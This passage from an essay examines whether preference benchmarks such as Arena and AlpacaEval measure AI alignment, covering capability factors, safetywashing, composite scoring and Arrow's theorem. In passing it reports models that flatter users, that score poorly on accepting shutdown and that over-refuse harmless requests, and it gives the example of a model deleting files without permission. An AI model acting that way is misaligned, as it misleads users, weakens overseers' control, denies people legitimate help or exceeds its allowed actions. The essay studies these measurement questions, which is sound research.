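The usual explanation is a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that explains much of the variation in models' scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for one in the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores on which the models differ most. This total explained 70.8% of the variation, compared with the roughly 8% expected if the tests were unrelated.

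Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale with the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model, with a benchmark in place of an opponent.

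They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is only a fifth of the possible combinations, but the benchmarks overlap enough to compare models that were never tested on the same one. GPT-4 came out at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation.

This doesn't prove that capability has only one dimension. Ho and colleagues assume a single number for simplicity and say that it can't capture everything. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the second dimension "Claudiness" after them. Earlier studies disagree about how dominant the general factor is. A study of 591 models found that it explained 66% of the variation, while a study of 29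 models found three separate factors.

A strong general factor would explain how IFEval, which only checks whether models follow simple instructions, could predict Arena votes so well. If alignment rose with the same factor, almost any good benchmark would track alignment.

### Is it capability or alignment that rises?

Ren and colleagues see this as a problem. They call it "safetywashing" when capability gains are presented as safety progress. To find out which tests allow it, they gave each model a capability score based on the 12 tests and calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the models' scores on alignment and safety tests. In every row below, a higher test score means better or safer behaviour.

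| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (knowing everyday moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (avoiding unethical behaviour in games) | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

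They conclude that preference benchmarks "largely measure upstream model capabilities". This is fair for MT-Bench but too strong for Arena. A factor that explains 70.8% of the variation in 12 capability tests typically correlates with each of them at about √0.708, or 0.84. MT-Bench's correlation with the factor is close to that, so it behaves much like another capability test. Arena's is well below it, so its votes reflect much besides capability, although some of that may be style.

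The results in the bottom half of the table weaken the proxy argument more. Among these models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic and no better at resisting jailbreaks. Because Ren and colleagues tested the same models throughout, we can use the formula for chained correlations to bound how MT-Bench correlated with the other tests. The correlation must have been at least 0.28 with TruthfulQA and between −0.98 and −0.07 with the sycophancy test. A researcher who used MT-Bench as a proxy for both would therefore have been right about TruthfulQA but wrong about sycophancy.

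A defender can reply that capability is part of alignment, because a model has to understand a request before it can do what the user wants. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with where safety researchers should spend their effort, and they argue for working on problems that scaling alone won't solve. Benchmark gains that come from capability can still show that this year's chatbots are more helpful, but they can't support a claim to have made models safer than scale alone would have.

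### Do aligned behaviours vary together?

The best evidence for the proxy argument comes from *Pressure Reveals Character*, which tests 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios where behaving well has a downside. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model has to stand by its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the behaviour of 24 models from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters, although Claude often gave different reasons.

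Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. The average correlation between pairs of behaviours was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. A single factor explained 60.2% of the variation, nearly as much as the capability factor explains in ordinary tests. The paper therefore suggests that future evaluations might use a few well-chosen behaviours as proxies for the rest.

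One exception is self-preservation, which had a correlation of −0.11 with the general factor. The paper suggests that pursuing a goal persistently may conflict with accepting shutdown. But with only 24 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, so it is safest to treat good conduct elsewhere as weak evidence about this behaviour.

The general factor also correlates with capability, at 0.72 across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method. The two share about half their variation, but with so few models the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 78%. The paper cites another benchmark, MASK, on which honesty did not correlate with capability.

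The behaviours may also vary together only because developers train for all of them at once, as the paper acknowledges. A company that puts a lot of effort into safety probably works on manipulation, privacy and honesty at the same time. A model trained only for honesty might not improve on the other behaviours.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) supports a narrower version of the claim. It found that models' refusals of very different harmful requests behave almost like a single trait, so a modest sample of requests may be enough to estimate how readily a model refuses in general. But the sample has to include several languages, because Claude and GPT models were safer in English than in other languages, while Grok and DeepSeek models were less safe in English.

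None of this shows that a preference score tracks the alignment factor, because *Pressure Reveals Character* compares the factor with capability, not with votes. A rough comparison is discouraging. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the HUMAINE survey, and no model beat it in the Arena votes that Khalaf's group analysed, but it came 14th of 24 in *Pressure Reveals Character*. Most of the models above it there were newer, but the older GPT-4o was also slightly ahead.

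### Comparing training methods on one base model

How much this evidence helps depends on what the score is for. Sun and colleagues, like most papers on training methods, start from one base model, train it in several ways and see which version scores highest. Correlations across released models don't support this use, as an imaginary example shows:

| Model | Preference score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
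| Small | 20 | 30 |
| Small, with extra training | 30 | 28 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 |
| Medium, with extra training | 60 | 48 |
| Large | 80 | 70 |
| Large, with extra training | 90 | 68 |

Across all six models, the correlation between score and quality is 0.97, but the extra training raises the score and lowers the quality every time. The high correlation comes entirely from differences in model size, and versions of the same base model are all the same size.

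This use requires an experiment that changes only the training, and Frick and colleagues ran one. They had Llama 3.1 8B generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, used nine reward models to choose among the answers, and trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices. Visitors to Arena then voted on the trained copies' answers. The table shows four of the nine reward models, with their accuracy and rank correlation on harder prompts.

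| Reward model | Accuracy on single votes | Rank correlation on whole models | Llama's rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1,216 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1,200 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1,173 |
| No extra training | – | – | 1,178 |

Skywork 27B ranked existing models almost exactly as voters did, but training a chatbot on its choices didn't improve it. OffsetBias 8B was much worse at ranking models, yet training on its choices produced a clearly better chatbot. Across all nine reward models, rank correlation with voters had almost no relationship with the trained chatbot's final rating. Accuracy on single votes predicted that rating better, with a correlation of up to 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest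 that a model in training can exploit any kind of prompt its reward model judges badly.

The 0.80 is the best of many figures they tried, and with nine reward models its margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. The failure of rank correlation is still a warning, because it is the number advertised for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A judge that ranks existing models correctly can still be a poor guide to which new training method people will like.

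Yang and colleagues' results show how unstable the order of methods can be. They scored each of their 14 versions on three preference benchmarks, and the rank correlations between the benchmarks follow from the published scores:

| Benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| AlpacaEval and MT-Bench | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| Arena-Hard and MT-Bench | 0.69 | −0.06 |

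For Llama, any of the three benchmarks could reliably separate good methods from bad ones. For Qwen, MT-Bench ranked the model without preference training fourth of 14, while the other two ranked it last or next to last. Qwen scored 7.71 out of 10 on MT-Bench before preference training, and no method changed that score by more than about 0.3, so MT-Bench's ranking of the Qwen models may be mostly chance.

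Sun and colleagues also had a mixture of clear and unclear results. Training on ready-made answers raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 8.1% to 20.8%, while training on answers Zephyr wrote itself raised it only to 13.7%. Chance can't explain that difference. The smaller Phi-2 scored 6.0% with ready-made answers and 4.2% with its own, a gap small enough that it might be due to chance.

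The premise that nobody tuned the models to the benchmark's quirks is also doubtful here. Yang and colleagues trained on preference labels from GPT-4 and used GPT-4o as the judge. The two probably rate responses similarly, so the winning method may have won partly because it best learned to produce what OpenAI's models rate highly. A small number of human votes on the best few versions would show how much this matters.

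A proxy can also stop working partway through training. Chen and colleagues compared win rates with ranking accuracy, which scores a model on stored answers instead of new ones. The two measures moved together while a model was still close to its starting point, but in opposite directions once training had taken it further away. The final version therefore needs its own tests of honesty and safety, even if the proxy worked at the beginning of training.

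With those precautions, comparing versions of one model is the most defensible use of a preference score, because differences in scale can't be mistaken for progress. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to it. Earlier image recognition researchers had measures of robustness that controlled for general ability, but the field gradually switched to measures that didn't. Once a score is popular, researchers can easily raise it by using a more capable model.

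### Comparing released models

Customers and journalists mostly use preference scores to compare finished models from different companies. Because these models differ in capability, a measure that works well within one model can mislead when used to compare them.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with the Brier score, which researchers use to test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose one model gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. It is useful for comparing ways to calibrate one model,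 but differences in the score between models mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

Preference scores need a similar check. Suppose a score correlates with capability at 0.79, as MT-Bench did, and capability correlates with alignment at 0.72, as in *Pressure Reveals Character*. Even if the score reflected nothing about alignment beyond capability, its correlation with alignment would be about 0.79 × 0.72 = 0.57. A correlation of 0.57 would therefore not show that voters reward good conduct. A more useful test is whether, among models of about equal capability, the ones voters prefer also behave better.

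Adjusting the benchmark can't replace this evidence. Gutierrez and colleagues reweighted exam questions to predict preferences and found that this works only if the exam already correlates positively with those preferences. They advise against using the method on arbitrary benchmarks.

### Following the field over years

The first difficulty in tracking progress over several years is that a fixed test stops distinguishing between models. If two models lead AlpacaEval's baseline by 800 and 900 rating points, their expected win rates are 99.0% and 99.4%, a difference of three or four instructions out of 805. Yet the stronger model would win 64% of the time in a direct contest between the two. Ho and colleagues address this by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both. Arena does something similar by continually adding new opponents.

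Scores that span several years are easy to misread, though. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A preference score and a safety score that both rose from 2023 to 2026 will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated among models released in the same year. To claim that the preference score tracks alignment, researchers would have to find the correlation among models released at about the same time.

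The size of the gains is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if someone's chance of beating another person on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the two increases don't necessarily reflect equal gains in mathematical ability. Similarly, a 100-point gain on Arena in 2026 may not be as large an improvement for users as one in 2024.

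The link between capability and good conduct may change over time. In Ren and colleagues' data from 2024, more capable models were more sycophantic. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, two years later, resisting sycophancy went together with nearly all the other good behaviours, and the models that did best overall were usually the more capable ones. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, so they don't prove a reversal, but developers may well have started training against sycophancy in between. Anyone using a preference score to track alignment over the years would have to remeasure how the score relates to honesty and safety for each new generation of models.

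## Would several benchmarks represent human preferences better than one?

A paper could report a factuality test and a test of conduct next to its preference score, which would cover more of what people want and make trade-offs visible. For example, researchers test whether models refuse dangerous requests and whether they also refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal. A developer who published only the refusal score could therefore make an overcautious model look safe.

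But someone still has to choose the tests and decide how much each should count.

### How much should each test count?

Suppose two models have these scores out of 100:

| Model | Preference | Factuality | Conduct | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | 80 |
| Q | 75 | 85 | 70 | 76.7 | 76 |

Q wins if the three tests count equally, and P wins if preference counts for 60%. P leads by 15 points on preference and Q by 25 on factuality, so P wins whenever preference has more than 25/15, or about 1.7, times the weight of factuality. Someone writing a wedding speech might weight preference that heavily, but a pharmacist checking doses probably wouldn't. More accurate scores would not settle the disagreement, because the weights, including Arena's default of 25% for factuality, are value judgements.

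Equal weights are also a value judgement, because how much each quality counts then depends on which tests are included. If a paper averages three preference benchmarks, one factuality test and one conduct test, preference makes up 60% of the result, even though nobody chose that weight. If each model's score is the same across the three preference benchmarks, P again beats Q by 80 to 76.

When Arena began ranking agents in June 2026, it averaged five signals. Two of them measured how quickly an agent recovers from a failed command and whether it tries to use tools that don't exist. These two measures of technical slips made up 40% of the average, as much as users' approval and praise together.

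Averaging also gives more influence to benchmarks whose scores vary more. Suppose models' win rates range from 10% to 90%, while the share of their claims that are true ranges only from 84% to 90%. A model with a 70% win rate and 84% true claims averages 77, and a model with 60% and 90% averages 75. The least accurate model ranks above the most accurate one because its win rate is 10 points higher. Designers can rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same spread, but a trivial difference in accuracy could then count as much as a large difference in win rate.

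Researchers can also learn weights from data. Gutierrez and colleagues did this for exam questions, with one set of weights to predict helpfulness and another to predict honesty. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the honesty weights raised the correlation with a reward model's honesty ranking from 0.20 to 0.71. Even with these weights, someone still has to decide how much honesty should count against helpfulness.

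### Arrow's theorem and unstable rankings

One way to avoid comparing different scales is to use only the order of the models on each test. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat such a benchmark as an election, in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950, then applies. With at least three tests and three models, no method of combining the orders into one ranking can meet all of these conditions:

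- No single test always decides the result.
- If every test puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- The method works for every possible combination of orders.

In practice, the third condition is usually the one that fails. Suppose a benchmark has five tests and ranks models by the share of contests they win against the other models:

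| Tests | Order of A and B | Order after adding C |
|---|---|---|
| Three tests | A, B | A, B, C |
| Two tests | B, A | B, C, A |

Before C is added, A wins three of five contests and B wins two. Afterwards, A wins six of ten and B wins seven, so B moves ahead. This happens because B beats C on all five tests and A beats C on only three, while the order of A and B on each test stays the same. Liu's group averaged places in two rankings when they combined IFEval with other benchmarks, and that method has the same weakness.

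Arrow's theorem doesn't cover benchmarks that average the scores themselves, because adding a new model doesn't change the other models' averages. But their rankings can change when one test is marked differently. Suppose the factuality test for P and Q consists of true-or-false questions, and someone replaces half the answers in the answer key with coin flips. Each model keeps half its old score and gets about 25 points by luck, so P drops from 60 to 55 and Q from 85 to 67.5. Q still leads on factuality, but with equal weights P now wins overall, by 71.7 to 70.8.

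### How large is the trade-off?

Zhang and Hardt call changes like these "irrelevant" because they don't alter the order of the existing models on any test. They measured how much such changes can disturb a benchmark's final ranking, and whether the disturbance is greater in benchmarks with more varied tests.

Their measure of diversity is

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

for n tests and m models. To find S, add up each model's places on all the tests, then sum the squared differences between these totals and their average. If three tests rank three models identically, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, S is 18 and the diversity is 0. If one test swaps the top two models, the totals are 4, 5 and 9, S is 14 and the diversity is 0.22. A diversity of 1 means that the tests have no overall agreement.

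To measure sensitivity, they searched for the irrelevant changes that alter the ranking most. They recorded how many pairs of models changed order and how far any one model moved, as a share of the furthest it could move. The table shows results for three of the seven score-averaging benchmarks they studied.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that changed order | Furthest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
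| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of fairly similar language tasks, while OpenLLM mixes common sense, mathematics and science. One of the 100 models in OpenLLM's ranking moved about 85 places. Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of model pairs that changed order and at 0.77 with the furthest move by any model. For eleven benchmarks that use only the order of models, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

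However, the changes to the score-averaging benchmarks were often drastic. The search could randomise about 99% of a test's answers, which practically removes the test. A more realistic warning is that 13% of OpenLLM's pairs still changed order when at least half of every test was left intact. For the order-based benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt looked only at the top fifth of the models. Seven of these benchmarks had just 26 models, so moving half the possible distance meant moving about two places.

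We should also expect some instability from a useful set of tests. If factuality and preference favour different models, the ranking should change when factuality is given less weight. Zhang and Hardt point out that copying one test many times gives a perfectly stable benchmark, but the copies add no coverage. Designers can measure the stability and coverage of their own benchmark with *BenchBench* (2024), a free program from Social Foundations of Computation.

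### Can a benchmark escape Arrow's theorem?

Arrow's theorem assumes a method that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real tests don't produce every combination. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, therefore studied a simple majority rule, which ranks A above B if more tests favour A than favour B. Adding new models can't change the order of A and B. However, the rule can produce a cycle, as it can with voters, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

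They tried the rule on published results for MMLU, treating several measures of accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two measures to one. How often the majority produced a consistent ranking depended on what the three measures were:

| Three measures used | Consistent rankings |
|---|---|
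| Three of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.8% |

Circular rankings cannot arise if the models can be placed on a line, such as from small to large, so that each measure scores one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. Three similar accuracy measures nearly always meet this condition. Measures of preference, factuality and conduct might not, and they are the kind of combination for which people want several tests.

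Most of these rankings covered only three to five models, and circles become more likely as models are added. Gordienko and colleagues suggest that if no model beats all the others, designers should publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This is more accurate than forcing the models into an order. But the majority rule still gives every test equal weight and ignores the size of each lead. Under this rule, P and Q would tie overall, since each wins one test and they tie on conduct.

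### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

Combining benchmarks helps only if each has reasonable construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity includes content validity, which means that the test covers all the important parts of the concept. This is close to what a benchmark needs to represent its target. Construct validity also includes convergent validity, which means that the results agree with tests of similar concepts, and discriminant validity, which means that they agree less with tests of different ones.

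Desai and colleagues checked this kind of agreement and found that safety tests with the same purpose often ranked models quite differently. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ agreed more with their results on reasoning tests than on other bias tests.

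Whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge was a better predictor of how closely their rankings agreed than whether they tested the same concept. A paper that reports AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all use LLM judges, may therefore provide less independent evidence than a reader would expect from three scores. Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, though, because a concept such as safety may have parts that aren't strongly correlated.

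In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 experts:

- 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. This was often the case for alignment concepts such as harmlessness.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12% took all their questions from datasets that were simply easy to obtain.
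- 16% used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing models.
- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist. Applied to AlpacaEval as a measure of alignment with human preferences, its main questions get mixed answers:

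| Question | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| Is the concept clearly defined? | The win rate is, but "alignment" often isn't, and one score combines accuracy, relevance and tone. |
| Does anything else affect the score? | There is a correction for length, but not for other features of style. |
| Are the tasks representative? | They resemble requests to an early chatbot. There are no long conversations or agent tasks. |
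| Could models have trained on the questions? | Yes, because the 805 instructions are public. |
| Could chance explain a difference? | A win rate near 50% can be off by about 3.5 points. |
| Has anyone studied the errors? | Dubois's group studied the effect of length, but a lost comparison doesn't record why the judge preferred the other answer. |
| Is there evidence of validity? | Its ranking once matched Arena's closely, but did so much less well in 2025. Neither result tests honesty or safety. |

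Bean and colleagues applied the checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged the benchmark generally valid for measuring school mathematics but less clearly valid for measuring "logical reasoning". AlpacaEval's validity also depends on what it is used to measure. It is a good measure of what GPT-4 Turbo prefers on short requests, a weaker measure of what people prefer, and a poor measure of alignment in the broad sense.

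### One number or several?

Designers with several valid tests can publish one composite score or a profile with a separate score for each test. A composite is easier to use for choosing a single model. It also makes selective reporting harder, provided the designers fix the formula in advance. With separate scores, a researcher could compare two equally good training methods on ten unrelated tests and publish only the five or so that the favoured method won by luck.

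The parts of a composite don't have to rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs, such as heartbeat and breathing. It is useful because doctors agree that its purpose is to find babies who need help quickly. Chatbot users have no such shared purpose. When test scores do rise together, as expected from the general capability factor, the choice of weights makes little difference and a composite loses little information.

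The main argument for a profile of separate scores is that a composite score lets a strength cancel out a serious weakness. A model that deletes files without permission can make up the lost points by writing emails people like. A profile also lets a pharmacist and a speechwriter weight the scores differently. Arena (2026) acknowledged in May that aggregated leaderboards "obscure key performance differences" between models that build websites, and added separate rankings by type of task.

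Arena's Coding Index of 22 November has both a composite score and separate signals. Claude Fable 5.2 led the composite by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 led on task completion, with 1,346 points to Fable's 1,338. A typical task cost $8.38 with Sonnet and $33.11 with Fable. The eight-point gap in completion might be due to chance, but a company that only needs finished code might reasonably choose the cheaper model.

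Profiles can become hard to use, since few readers will compare 37 scores for each of 20 models. The *Alignment Leaderboard*, which tests 37 behaviours in six categories, deals with this by listing each model's overall score beside its weakest area. Another option is to set minimum scores. If a hospital requires at least 65 on factuality, it would reject P however much people like it. The minimum is also a value judgement, but an explicit one.

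For most purposes, designers should publish the profile along with a composite score and its weights. They should also say how much the weights can change without changing the ranking. For P and Q, they could state in one sentence that P leads only if preference has more than 1.7 times the weight of factuality.

### What to report with a single preference benchmark

Some papers will still report only one preference benchmark, perhaps because the researchers can't afford more. Readers can judge the result if the paper states:

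- the exact instructions, judge and opponent, including any changes from the standard version
- the win rate before and after training, with margins of error and with and without a correction for length
- how many versions the researchers tried, and whether they used the same benchmark to choose the best one
- whether the training data came from the judge or a related model
- which qualities they did not test, and the results of any other tests they ran
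- what evidence they have that the score tracks the quality they claim to have improved, among models like theirs.

A paper could report its result and the limits of that result in a few sentences: "On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, our model's win rate against the standard baseline rose from 20% to 26%, with a margin of error of about 3 points on each figure. After correction for length, it rose from 19% to 22%. We used the same benchmark to choose the best of six versions, and we trained on preferences from GPT-4, which is closely related to the judge. We did not test honesty or safety." Readers would learn much more from this than from the statement that the model is "better aligned with human preferences", and they could see that much of the gain may come from longer answers.
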